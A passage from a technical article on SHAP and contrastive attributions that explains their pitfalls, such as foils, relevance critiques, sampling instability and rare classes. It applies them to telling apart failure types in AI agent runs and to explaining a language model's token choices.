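All four rows describe models that give the same output for every real case. Under conditional drawing, listing C as a separate feature cuts the value of B by more than half, and even the combined value of B and C is less than the value of B when C is not listed. Under independent drawing, the value of B depends on which of two identical columns the model reads. Kumar and colleagues work out the conditional case in general terms and point out the danger for fairness audits. If B is a protected attribute and C is a harmless-looking stand-in for it, two auditors who list different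 features will report different amounts for the same behavior.

### Support for one class over another

A positive value for class P is not evidence for P over Q. Take again the version of the agent-run classifier in which run length has a weight of 1.5 in the state-loss logit, so that length gets +2 in the tool-error logit and −1 in the margin. Now stretch the run from 30 steps to 50:

| Length | Tool-error logit | State-loss logit | Probability of tool error |
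|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 5 | 4.5 | 62% |
| 50 steps | 7 | 7.5 | 38% |

The extra length raises the tool-error logit by 2 points, consistent with the positive value, but the prediction switches to state loss. The negative value for the margin correctly indicates that the extra length shifts the prediction away from tool error.

Similarly, a negative value for one class does not show which other classes gain. If the garden classifier sees a beaked bird whose coat is half white, the white gets $-4 \times (0.5 - 0.25) = -1$ in the crow logit. In this classifier the magpie gains, because white raises the magpie logit. If white instead lowered the magpie logit as steeply as it lowers the crow logit, the crow's value would still be −1, but the balance between crow and magpie would not change, and only the squirrel would gain. To find out which classes gain, the analyst has to attribute the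 other logits as well.

### The model and the event

SHAP values explain a model's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. Suppose a developer reads the log of the 30-step run and finds that the agent recovered from the tool error at once but later forgot what it had already booked. The run's true label is then state loss. The margin attribution is still (0, 1, 1), because the calculation doesn't use the true label.

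"The tool error made the classifier favor tool error" is therefore a fair reading of the values, but "the tool error made the run fail" needs other evidence, such as repeating the run with a working tool. The values also don't show whether the prediction was wrong. Kumar and colleagues mention an experiment by Weerts and colleagues that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

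### Does the average make a sensible foil?

Kumar and colleagues also object to using the average output as a foil, because there may be no case with that output. The moving company's model outputs 1 for a man who lifts well and 0 for everyone else, and its average output is 0.5. The question "Why did he score 1 rather than 0.5?" is strange because no applicant can score 0.5. Kumar and colleagues add that nobody who understands the situation would have expected the average.

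The natural reply is to choose better references. As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, Merrick and Taly's framework explains why the model gave this output rather than the output of some actual reference case. If the company compares the man only with the rejected applicants, who all scored exactly 0, the base value is 0. This group is 80% men and 20% women, and none of them lifts well, so sex gets 0.1 and lifting gets 0.9.

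This answers the complaint about impossible foils, but the two values still average the comparison with a rejected man (0 and 1) and the comparison with a rejected woman (0.5 and 0.5), so they are correct for the group as a whole but not for anyone in it. Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging over many contrasts is a sensible way to explain anything, since Miller found that people pick out a few contrasts and ignore the rest. An analyst can partly address this objection by reporting the comparisons with men and with women separately.

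Even with a realistic foil, the values also don't show what a person should change. If the rejected woman trained hard and improved only her lifting, her score would stay at 0, because this is an "and" model. Her 0.5 for lifting therefore doesn't mean that lifting is half of what she needs.

### Logical relevance and SHAP

The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and his collaborators criticize SHAP more harshly. According to *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), SHAP can rank features that are irrelevant to a prediction above features that determine it, even when the software computes every value exactly.

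The smallest example comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. A model has two features, each 0 or 1:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the case (1, 1), the output is 1, and it would be 1 for any $x_2$ as long as $x_1$ is 1. Yet the SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero when the background is all four inputs, equally weighted. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature fixed, 1 with only $x_1$ fixed, 1.25 with only $x_2$ fixed, and 1 with both fixed. $x_1$ adds 0.25 if it enters first and subtracts 0.25 if it enters second, which averages to zero. $x_2$ adds 0.5 if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its value is 0.25. Adjusting the outputs in the first two rows can make the value of $x_2$ as large as one likes while that of $x_1$ stays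 at zero.

The critics define relevance with two kinds of explanation, both of which are sets of features:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set that guarantees the prediction. If the features in the set keep their values, the prediction stays the same however the others change.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set that can alter the prediction. If the features in the set may change while all others keep their values, some change leads to a different prediction.

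A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, or equivalently to at least one contrastive explanation. In the example, the only explanation of either kind is $\{x_1\}$. This makes $x_1$ relevant and $x_2$ irrelevant, yet $x_1$ gets a value of zero and $x_2$ gets 0.25.

These sets also distinguish the "and" model from the "or" model, which SHAP could not do. At (1, 1), the "and" model has two contrastive explanations, A alone and B alone, because changing either one alters the output. The "or" model has one, A and B together.

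"Contrastive" has a weaker meaning here than in "why P rather than Q?", because any different prediction counts. Requiring the new prediction to be Q adds a foil. For the original agent run, with state loss as the foil, changing the tool-error flag alone or the overflow flag alone produces a tie. If a tie doesn't count as a change, the only contrastive explanation consists of both flags. Run length isn't part of it, which agrees with the margin attribution but not with the attribution of the tool-error logit.

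### How serious is the disagreement?

Comparing the case with one reference at a time shows where the odd values in the two-feature example come from:

| Reference | Output of the reference | Value of $x_1$ | Value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The value for $x_1$ is zero because it averages effects of opposite sign. A more specific reference removes the zero but fixes only part of the problem. The values match the logical verdict when the reference is (0, 1), but not when it is (0, 0). From (0, 0), changing $x_1$ alone would take the output from −0.5 to 1, yet $x_2$ gets twice as much credit as $x_1$, because setting $x_2$ first raises the output to 1.5 and setting $x_1$ then lowers it to 1.

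Much of the dispute is about what "irrelevant" means. Merrick and Taly call a feature irrelevant if it never affects the output for any input, and they prove that such a feature gets zero against every reference. The critics use the word for a feature that isn't needed for the particular prediction being explained. In an example from Huang and Marques-Silva, a model has three features that are each 0 or 1. It outputs the second feature if the first is 1, and the third if the first is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the model outputs the second feature, which is 0, and the third has no effect. SHAP still gives the third feature 1/8, because in half of the background cases the first feature is 0 and the model outputs the third.

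That value of 1/8 is a reasonable answer to "why does this output differ from the average?" but a poor answer to "what determined this output?". If the user treats the switch position as given and restricts the background to cases that share it, the third feature gets zero, but so does the switch, even though it is relevant.

Some of the critics' examples are weaker than others. The critics compute their averages as if every possible input were equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. Several early examples also treat class labels as numbers and so average class 0 with class 7, whereas SHAP users normally explain logits or probabilities. Among the critics, Létoffé and colleagues answer the second point by constructing models with continuous and even smooth outputs that behave in the same way. They also prove that for any number of yes-or-no features from four upward, there is a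 model and a case for which an irrelevant feature has the largest SHAP value. These proofs show that the problem can occur in almost any type of model, but not how often it occurs in models that people train.

Another defense of SHAP is that it has proved its worth in leading journals and that Lundberg and Lee's paper has more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote other researchers making this defense in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* and reply that popularity can't establish rigor. They are right, but they also say that the most significant conclusions of the many publications based on SHAP need reassessment. That seems too sweeping for studies that only asked how predictions differ from an average.

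### Repairs to the formula

The critics have changed their view of what is wrong with Shapley values. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that the formula counts some coalitions it should leave out. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that Shapley values for models can be defined in other ways, and defends its chosen definition as the well-established one. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) blames the definition of $v(S)$, the value of a coalition, rather than the Shapley formula.

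The critics' replacement sets $v(S)$ to 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, any coalition that contains $x_1$ is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. So $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0, as they intended. With this definition, a feature's attribution is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

But the new scores are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the prediction, and they have no unit for measuring how much it mattered. Each feature also scores 0.5 in both the "and" model and the "or" model, so the scores don't distinguish these models any better than SHAP does. Listing the contrastive explanations themselves is a better way to find out which changes would alter the prediction.

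Guarantees are also hard to check. Huang and Marques-Silva show that, if P differs from NP as is widely conjectured, any Shapley values that respected relevance would be impractical to compute exactly for large models in one broad family of classifiers. nuSHAP therefore estimates the new scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks only a sample of cases to decide whether a coalition guarantees the prediction, so the guarantee could fail on an untested input.

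Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using 50 test cases from each tabular dataset and 20 images of handwritten digits. They measured the overlap between the two methods' top five features on a scale from 0 to 1, giving more weight to higher ranks. The average overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, between 0.3 and 0.4 for census incomes, and about zero for the digits. The two methods clearly measure different things on all but the simplest problems. The experiment can't show which ranking is more useful, because it takes nuSHAP, the critics' measure, as the standard.

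### The same case, explained twice

These problems would remain even if SHAP values were computed exactly. In practice, most people estimate them from a random sample of background cases, and a second sample can give a different explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom a credit model confidently rejects. The first run of SHAP lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. The second run, with the same model and applicant, lists savings, checking account status and credit history.

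To see how common this is, the researchers trained five types of model on four datasets and explained each test case five times, with a new background of 100 cases each time. Five runs give ten pairs to compare. Some disagreement is inevitable, so they needed a yardstick. They took a ranking, randomly perturbed it twice, and used the average difference between the two perturbed copies. The share of pairs whose top three features differed by more than this was highest for a neural network called FT-Transformer:

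| Dataset | Test cases | Pairs beyond the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 9,192 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 49% |

Even the leading feature sometimes changed between runs, not just the third and fourth. On German Credit and Diabetes, it held its position in about 96% to 97% of runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, which concerns borrowers who fall seriously behind on payments, it held its position in only 70.2% of runs, and two runs had different leading features 42.9% of the time. This dataset has ten features, and the software was allowed enough evaluations to cover all 1,024 coalitions, so the variation must come from the choice of background cases.

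The values were much steadier than their ranks. The overall distance between the two lists of values exceeded the threshold for that measure in almost no pair. In Give Me Some Credit, values from a random background were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those computed with the full training set, on a scale where 1 is a probability of 100%. Hwang and colleagues think that the top features often have nearly equal values, so a tiny shift reorders them. If two features that each added about one percentage point swap places, the explanation barely changes for a reader who sees the values, but it looks different to one who sees only the ranks.

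Uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, confident predictions had the less stable explanations for several types of model. The researchers suggest this is because confident predictions can have smaller values, which leaves smaller gaps between neighboring features.

Selecting 100 cases to resemble the whole training set reduced disagreement about the leading feature only from 42.9% to 32.0%. Replacing the training data with 100 cluster centers made repeated runs agree closely, but it also changed the reference group. In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, between 78% and 90% of the resulting explanations had a top three that differed from the full-background version by more than the yardstick.

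The study's yardstick depends on how strongly the researchers chose to perturb the rankings, and exceeding it isn't a test of statistical significance. On German Credit, which has 16 features, the software also sampled the coalitions, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of that sampling from the effect of the background. They did isolate the effect of retraining the model, which usually changed the explanations more than a new background did on the two small datasets. On the two large ones, the background had the larger effect.

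Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread. This is slow for a whole dataset, since one set of explanations for the 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor. But that is roughly ten seconds per borrower, so five runs are practical for a single case. If the same feature doesn't rank first in all five, the explanation should give the amounts and their ranges and leave out the ranking.

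## Explaining one type of failure rather than failure in general

A developer with one failed run can name the failure, name a foil and attribute the margin between the two. When there are hundreds of failed runs, many people take the simpler approach of labeling each run a success or a failure, training one model on that label, and ranking the features by their average absolute SHAP value. The ranking mostly shows what failures have in common, which is little help in deciding whether to repair the agent's tools or its memory.

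### What a success-or-failure label leaves out

Suppose the developer of the agent-run classifier merges tool error and state loss into a single failure class. The log-odds of failure over success are then

$$\log\bigl(\exp(n+2e)+\exp(n+2c)\bigr) = n + \log\bigl(\exp(2e)+\exp(2c)\bigr)$$

where $n$ is run length in tens of steps, $e$ is the tool-error flag and $c$ is the overflow flag. The formula treats the two flags alike. A different classifier, in which overflow pointed to tool errors and the tool-error flag pointed to state loss, would have exactly the same failure score. No attribution of this score can therefore recover which flag goes with which failure.

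Take the 30-step run with a tool error and a second 30-step run, a state loss, that overflowed its context but had no tool error ($n = 3$, $e = 0$, $c = 1$). Against all runs, with the four combinations of flags equally common, the values are:

| Run and explained output | Run length | Tool-error flag | Overflow flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-error run, failure over success | 2 | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| State-loss run, failure over success | 2 | −0.39 | 0.61 |
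| Tool-error run, tool error over state loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| State-loss run, tool error over state loss | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Run length has the largest attribution in both failure explanations but no effect on the margin between the two types. The overflow flag's attribution changes sign. In the tool-error run, the lack of an overflow lowers the failure score, because overflowing is one way to fail, but raises the margin, because an overflow would have indicated the other type of failure.

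Explaining the success class as well adds no information. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) shows both explanations for one loan applicant. The probability of good credit falls from an average of 0.7 to 0.32 for this applicant, while the probability of bad credit rises from 0.3 to 0.68. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so each feature's attribution has the same size in both explanations but the opposite sign.

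### What averaging hides

A classifier with a separate class for each type of failure gives separate attributions for each type, but the usual summary loses this distinction by averaging their absolute values over the classes. For the tool-error run, the attributions to run length and the two flags are (2, 1, 0) for the tool-error logit and (2, 0, −1) for the state-loss logit, so the averages are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The state-loss run has attributions (2, −1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which give the same averages even though the run failed in a different way.

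In the average over classes, a cause that all failures share keeps its full value because it contributes to every class. A cause specific to one type contributes to only one class, so it loses half its value with two types and would lose nine tenths with ten.

Switching to the margin removes run length, but averaging over cases can still go wrong:

| Margin of tool error over state loss | Run length | Tool-error flag | Overflow flag |
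|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-error run | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| State-loss run | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Signed average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of absolute values | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The zeros in the third row are a general result. If an analyst explains every case in the background against that same background, drawing absent features independently, the signed average is zero for every feature in every model. Swapping a case with its reference reverses the sign of each SHAP value, and the average includes each pair in both directions, so the values cancel. The absolute values don't cancel, and they correctly show that both flags matter, but they omit the direction, which distinguishes the two failures.

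Bowen and Ungar (2020), in *Generalized SHAP*, apply SHAP to functions of a model's output, including the probability that every case in a sample belongs to one class rather than another. They warn that a sample that mixes classes gives zero for every feature. In their example, which uses only versicolour irises, petal length was the most important feature for distinguishing them from either of the other two species, but it had a larger share against virginica than against setosa.

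### When one type is rare

If state losses make up 2% of all runs, comparisons with them get only 2% of the weight in an explanation that uses all runs as the background. A random background of 100 runs has a 13% chance of containing no state losses.

Rarity also pushes a feature down the ranking. In a linear model, a yes-or-no feature with weight $\beta$ that is "yes" in a share $p$ of cases has an average absolute SHAP value of

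$$p\,|\beta|(1-p) + (1-p)\,|\beta|\,p = 2\,|\beta|\,p(1-p)$$

when the cases and the background are the same data. The overflow flag has a weight of 2 in the state-loss logit, so the results are:

| Share of runs that overflow | Value in a run that overflowed | Value in a run that did not | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.36 |
| 2% | 1.96 | −0.04 | 0.08 |

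All three rows use the same model. As overflows become rarer, the flag's attribution grows in the explanation of a run with an overflow and shrinks almost to zero in the summary.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, tried to correct for this. Their network predicted deaths in hospital from 21 measurements of patients, 8.8% of whom had died. They compared a background with that share of deaths to one in which half the patients had died, and then also balanced the set of patients whose predictions were explained. Balancing removed most of the odd points from the plots, such as a patient whose age effect broke the general pattern. New models built from the top-ranked variables were also better at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived. The most and least important variables hardly changed.

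The 1.96 in the table is the correct value against a background where 2% of runs overflow, so Liu and colleagues aren't quite right to argue that an unbalanced background probably leads to overestimated values for the rare class. Balancing the background changes the question from "why this patient rather than the average patient?" to "why this patient rather than an even mix of survivors and patients who died?". The right groups also have to be balanced, because a background that is half failures and half successes still contains few state losses if most of the failures are tool errors.

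Scarce data also make the model itself less certain. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a simulation with ten features in two groups of five, strongly correlated within each group. The researchers trained 30 models and checked whether the more important feature in each same-group pair was the same across models. With equally common classes, 7 of the 20 pairs were unstable. With one rare case for every three common ones, 19 were unstable, and at one to five, all 20 were. When there are fewer rare cases, the data constrain the model less, so models that use different features can fit almost equally well. The simulation concerns highly correlated features, whose rankings are fragile anyway, but logs of agent runs probably contain many of them.

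An explanation of a rare class can be stable without being useful. In *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) studied a network that predicts frost in Polish municipalities, using data in which 1% of cases were frost events. For each frost event in the test data, they generated 100 similar cases with the same prediction and averaged the explanations, giving closer cases more weight. With integrated gradients, this average ranked the features almost exactly as the original explanation did, with a mean correlation of 0.98. Yet the network's F1 score for frost, which combines the share of frosts it predicted with the share of its frost predictions that were correct, was only 0.51 out of 1.

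### What an agent study found

*From Features to Actions*, by Chaduvula and colleagues, is the most relevant study of agents. It begins with ordinary classifiers that separate IT jobs from other jobs. Their rankings of important words stayed fairly stable under small changes to the text, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a neural network. The study then turns to agents, whose failures can develop over many steps.

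One set of runs came from TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 customer-service tasks such as changing a booking. A language model read the log of each run, without being told the outcome, and flagged violations of six rules of behavior. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six flags and computed SHAP values for the regression:

| Violation | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs | Average absolute SHAP value |
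|---|---|---|---|
| Actions don't fit the user's goal | 63% | 42% | 0.473 |
| Inconsistent tracking of state | 53% | 19% | 0.422 |
| Incorrect tool call | 32% | 45% | 0.415 |
| Wrong choice of tool | 26% | 29% | 0.122 |
| Failure to notice or recover from errors | 68% | 68% | 0.115 |
| Departure from the plan | 21% | 13% | 0.090 |

State-tracking violations were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with such a violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. The numbers behind these rates are small, 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, and a standard 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 6.3. (The study's overall results list 22 failures and 28 successes, so the two sets of figures don't quite match.)

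The SHAP ranking puts incorrect tool calls almost level with state tracking, although incorrect tool calls were flagged more often in successful runs. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these flags capture minor errors the agent can recover from, perhaps in runs that attempt more complex tool use. Their plot of individual SHAP values shows the difference in direction, which is lost when absolute values are averaged.

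The ranking also depends on how common each violation is. If the 50 runs served as both the explained cases and the background, the formula for yes-or-no features implies regression weights of about 0.97 for state tracking and 0.95 for actions that don't fit the goal. The latter would then rank first only because they occurred in half of the runs, compared with about a third for state-tracking violations. Departures from the plan rank last because they were the rarest violation, even though their implied weight of 0.33 is larger than the weights for tool choice and error recovery.

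In the logs from the airline tasks, the agent's understanding of a booking typically drifted from the actual booking while each early step still looked reasonable, until a late tool call did damage the agent couldn't undo. In the logs from AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, one wrong choice of tool could end the run. The judge flagged tool choice in 15 of the 31 AssistantBench failures and in neither of the two successes, but two successes are too few to show much. A SHAP value for a whole-run flag doesn't show at which step the problem began.

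Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can summarize which behaviors are associated with failure, but that diagnosing a particular run requires its log. Their results support this conclusion for the model they explained. Two limits of the design produced these results, and each needs a different remedy.

**The explained model is a stand-in.** The SHAP values describe a regression on six flags, not the agent that booked the flights. To find out whether losing track of the booking caused a failure, someone would have to restore the correct state partway through the run and let the agent continue. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (Nguyen and Ghose, 2026) uses a similar design to grade summaries. A language model answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and an ensemble of decision trees turns the answers into a score. SHAP values for such trees can be exact and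 are useful for finding the questions that lowered a score, but they can't explain why the language model answered "no" to one of them.

**The labels contain no failure types.** The regression learned to separate success from failure. "Inconsistent tracking of state" was one of its inputs, not an outcome, so the model has no margin between state loss and tool error to explain. People could read the failed runs, assign a type to each, and train a classifier on the types, although 19 failures are too few for a reliable one. They would also have to assign the types without using the flags. If the state-tracking flag decides which runs count as state losses, the classifier will learn that definition and the SHAP values will reflect it.

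Fixing one limit does not fix the other. A classifier with good labels for failure types would still be a stand-in for the agent, and experiments on the agent itself would still merge the failure types if they recorded only success or failure.

### Lessons from fault diagnosis

Engineers faced this problem with machines before it arose with agents. For instance, a dataset from a 2021 competition covers a production line for electrical fuses with eight labeled faults. Ramezani, Amirlatifi and colleagues, in *Explainable Machinery Faults Prediction Using Ensemble Tree Classifiers*, trained classifiers on these labels instead of a single pooled one and used SHAP to look for the signals most important for each fault. But each explanation targets one class, so a signal that accompanies every fault can appear in all eight lists. The data also contain only three or four experiments per fault, and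 a random forest failed to recognize one of the faults.

#### Clustering the SHAP values

An engineer who lacks labels for every type of failure can compute SHAP values for many faulty cases and group the cases with similar values. Cohen, Huan and Ni (2023), in *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis*, did this with simulated jet engines. Their network had seven outputs: the engine's health, its remaining life, and whether each of five components would fail. They clustered the SHAP values for each output separately, then searched for rules with at most two conditions that picked out each cluster. For example, the rule for the main cluster of predicted fan failures was low fan speeds, and 97% of the cases that met this rule belonged to the cluster.

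Of the 16 clusters, 12 had a rule with a precision above 0.85. The abstract calls all 16 equipment failure clusters, but two concern health and two concern remaining life. Of the 12 component failure clusters, eight had a rule above that threshold. This is still a good result for such short rules, which give engineers specific conditions to check.

But the rules don't distinguish one component's failure from another's. Cohen and colleagues clustered each output separately, so the two fan clusters are both groups of predicted fan failures. They may represent two kinds of fan failure, or one kind under different flying conditions. The clusters for remaining life differed mainly in altitude, which suggests that operating conditions alone can produce clusters.

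Another experiment in the same study did separate fault types. It used 59,077 measurement images from semiconductor manufacturing. Experts had labeled about 1,000 of them as one of two faults. Clustering features extracted from the images didn't isolate either fault. When the researchers trained a classifier on the labels and clustered its SHAP values, most cases of one fault fell into one cluster, and the other fault was mostly split between two more. The classifier had already learned to distinguish the faults from the labels, so the clusters reflected a known distinction rather than a new one.

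#### Starting from healthy data

Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, detected faults without using fault labels. They recorded the vibrations and sound of a circuit breaker as it opened, and trained a network to compress and reconstruct recordings of the healthy breaker. Because the network reconstructs unfamiliar recordings badly, they classified a recording as faulty if its reconstruction error was more than three standard deviations above the average for healthy recordings. This rule detected 98.21% of the faults they had introduced.

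To separate the faults, they sorted the compressed recordings into five clusters and trained a classifier to reproduce the clusters. They then explained its predictions with integrated gradients, using the average healthy recording as the baseline. The clusters matched the true conditions well. Of the 14 misplaced recordings, 13 were mix-ups between a weak spring alone and a weak spring with a worn damper.

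Those two faults also got similar explanations. Hsu and colleagues reasonably take the similarity as a hint that the faults are related, but an engineer deciding whether to replace the damper needs to know how they differ. Both faults differ from a healthy breaker largely because of the spring, so a healthy baseline emphasizes what they share. Explaining the margin between the two clusters, or using a baseline of recordings with only a weak spring, would target the damper. The researchers tried neither, so their study shows that healthy data are a good basis for detecting faults but not how well attribution could separate the two that are hardest to tell apart.

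#### Matching the context

An anomaly may also look strange only because of its circumstances, such as high electricity use on a cold night. In *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025) therefore explain each anomaly against the 100 most similar training cases, with more weight on features that were important in a random forest. Across five datasets, this reduced the variation between repeated explanations by about 38% on average.

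Matching can remove influences that an anomaly shares with ordinary cases, such as the season. But the study had no fault types, so it couldn't test whether the explanations distinguish a broken appliance from an open window. Using the method to tell faults apart would also be difficult because each anomaly has its own background, which makes values from different anomalies hard to average or compare. Another obstacle is that the method explains the model's forecast of energy use, while the anomaly is the gap between that forecast and the meter reading.

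### When the model chose the wrong type

Suppose again that the log of the 30-step run reveals a state loss, although the classifier predicted a tool error. "Why did the model get this wrong?" can mean at least three things:

| Question | Explained output | Values against all runs |
|---|---|---|
| What raised the score of the wrong answer? | Tool-error logit | (2, 1, 0) |
| What counted for and against the right answer? | State-loss logit | (2, 0, −1) |
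| What made the wrong answer beat the right one? | Margin of tool error over state loss | (0, 1, 1) |

Judging by the values for the wrong answer, the classifier seems to give too much weight to run length and the tool error. The values for the right answer show that it also relies on context overflow to predict state loss, but this agent lost track of a booking without overflowing its context. The margin is the best place to start, but run length drops out of it, and the class attributions help the developer choose a repair. Here the developer could add a feature that records repeated or contradictory bookings. SHAP can't identify that missing feature, because it only assigns values to features the model already has.

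Bowen and Ungar instead propose attributing the model's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction was. This shows which features made the error larger or smaller. But a loss based only on the probability of the true class is the same no matter which wrong class has the remaining probability, so, much like a failure label, it doesn't distinguish between types of error.

Their own example shows another difficulty. They asked why a model of economic growth failed to predict the 2008–2009 recession. Its $R^2$, a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.40 on the training years to −3.13. They blame the high level of real-estate lending. However, the base value, which they computed from shuffled data, fell by 3.66, from −0.28 to −3.94, slightly more than the drop in fit. By the sum rule, the feature values together account for none of that drop, even if their relative sizes changed.

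With only two classes, the margin is the only contrast, and an error is either a false alarm or a miss. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) examined both kinds of error in a model for detecting toxic comments, which made 118 false alarms and 120 misses on 4,000 test comments. In the errors they looked at, the attributions for false alarms were often concentrated on a single trigger word, such as a political insult quoted ironically, while those for misses were weak and spread out because the hostility was indirect. These patterns make sense, but they come from selected examples, not a count over all 238 errors. A few insulting words also dominated the explanation of a comment that the model had correctly flagged, so concentration alone doesn't reveal a mistake.

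People can easily confuse the right answer with the model's answer when they read such explanations. In the user study in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), 22 participants saw SHAP explanations and had to predict how the model would classify a sample that it misclassified. Fifteen of them gave the sample's correct label but failed to predict the model's behavior. An explanation of an error should therefore state the correct label and the predicted label before it gives any attribution values.

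### A procedure for separating two types

The following steps assume that the developer has a classifier with a class for each type of failure.

1. **Name both types.** Write a rule that lets two people reading the same log assign the same type, and don't base it on features that the classifier uses. "The agent repeated a booking it had already made" is a better rule for state loss than "the context overflowed". Then check on new cases that the classifier can tell the two types apart, because the attributions of a model that can't do so have little to offer.
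2. **Fix one shared background.** An equal number of runs of each type is a sensible default, since it keeps a rare type from disappearing. Save the sample and use it for every run, since a new sample can change an explanation by itself, as Hwang and colleagues found.
3. **Attribute the margin.** Use the type in question as the fact and the other type as the foil. Keep the two class attributions too, because they help to interpret values near zero.
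4. **Average signed values within one type.** Report the average absolute value next to the signed average. Keep misclassified runs in a separate group, because they can have the opposite signs.

For the last step, suppose there are three runs with tool errors, explained against the original background means:

| Run | Run length | Tool-error flag | Overflow flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps, no overflow | 0 | 1 | 1 |
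| 50 steps, no overflow | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 steps, overflow | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Signed average | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Average absolute value | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The tool-error flag has the same average in both rows, so it points the same way in every run. The overflow flag does not, which suggests the third run is worth examining separately. The classifier rates the two failures equally likely for that run, which may be a mixture of both.

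In a linear model, the signed average for a type has a simple form. If $\bar{x}_i^P$ is the average of feature $i$ over runs of type P, and $\mu_i$ is its background mean, then

$$\bar\phi_i^P = (\beta_i^P - \beta_i^Q)(\bar{x}_i^P - \mu_i)$$

Subtracting the corresponding average for runs of type Q removes the background altogether:

$$\bar\phi_i^P - \bar\phi_i^Q = (\beta_i^P - \beta_i^Q)(\bar{x}_i^P - \bar{x}_i^Q)$$

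For the original tool-error run and the state-loss run, this gives (0, 1, 1) − (0, −1, −1) = (0, 2, 2). The result doesn't depend on which shared background the developer picked, though in a nonlinear model it usually would.

Comparing types of failure can't reveal a defect that every run shares, such as a missing instruction in the agent's prompt. David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *Semantic Feature Analysis* when they compared passing and failing runs to improve agents' prompts, so they added a separate check for defects that occur in every run. Their software also changes a prompt only if a decision tree can predict the outcome of unseen runs from the extracted features with an F1 score of at least 0.6. Developers who compare failure types could use both safeguards, with a cutoff suited to their own data.

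## Explaining why a language model chose a wrong token

When an agent calls the wrong tool or loses track of a booking, its language model has at some point written the wrong words. A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it computes a logit for each one. An analyst can therefore explain why the model chose one token rather than another by using the margin between their logits, as with any two classes.

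### Tens of thousands of classes

A vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them would be ungrammatical or off topic at any given position, so much of the chosen token's logit reflects features it shares with the plausible alternatives. For this reason, Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied contrastive explanations to language models. They gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". An ordinary attribution assigned most of the importance to "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" end that way too. The important word was "dog" when the foil was "crying" and "stop" when it was "walking".

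Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose three words contribute the following amounts to the logits:

| Explained output | stop | dog | from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "barking" | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| "crying" | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| "walking" | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| "barking" minus "crying" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "barking" minus "walking" | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The mean contrast would not help much here, because "from" rules out nearly all the other tokens and would come first again.

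Without a foil, the analyst also has to choose whether to explain the token's logit, probability or log-probability. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, compared the three on 120 questions and found correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 between their rankings of the prompt's tokens. With a foil, logits and log-probabilities give the same answer, because the softmax denominators cancel when one log-probability is subtracted from the other.

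Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods. Let $q_t$ be the model's output for the chosen token, $q_f$ its output for the foil, and $x_i$ the list of numbers that represents input token $i$. The contrastive scores are

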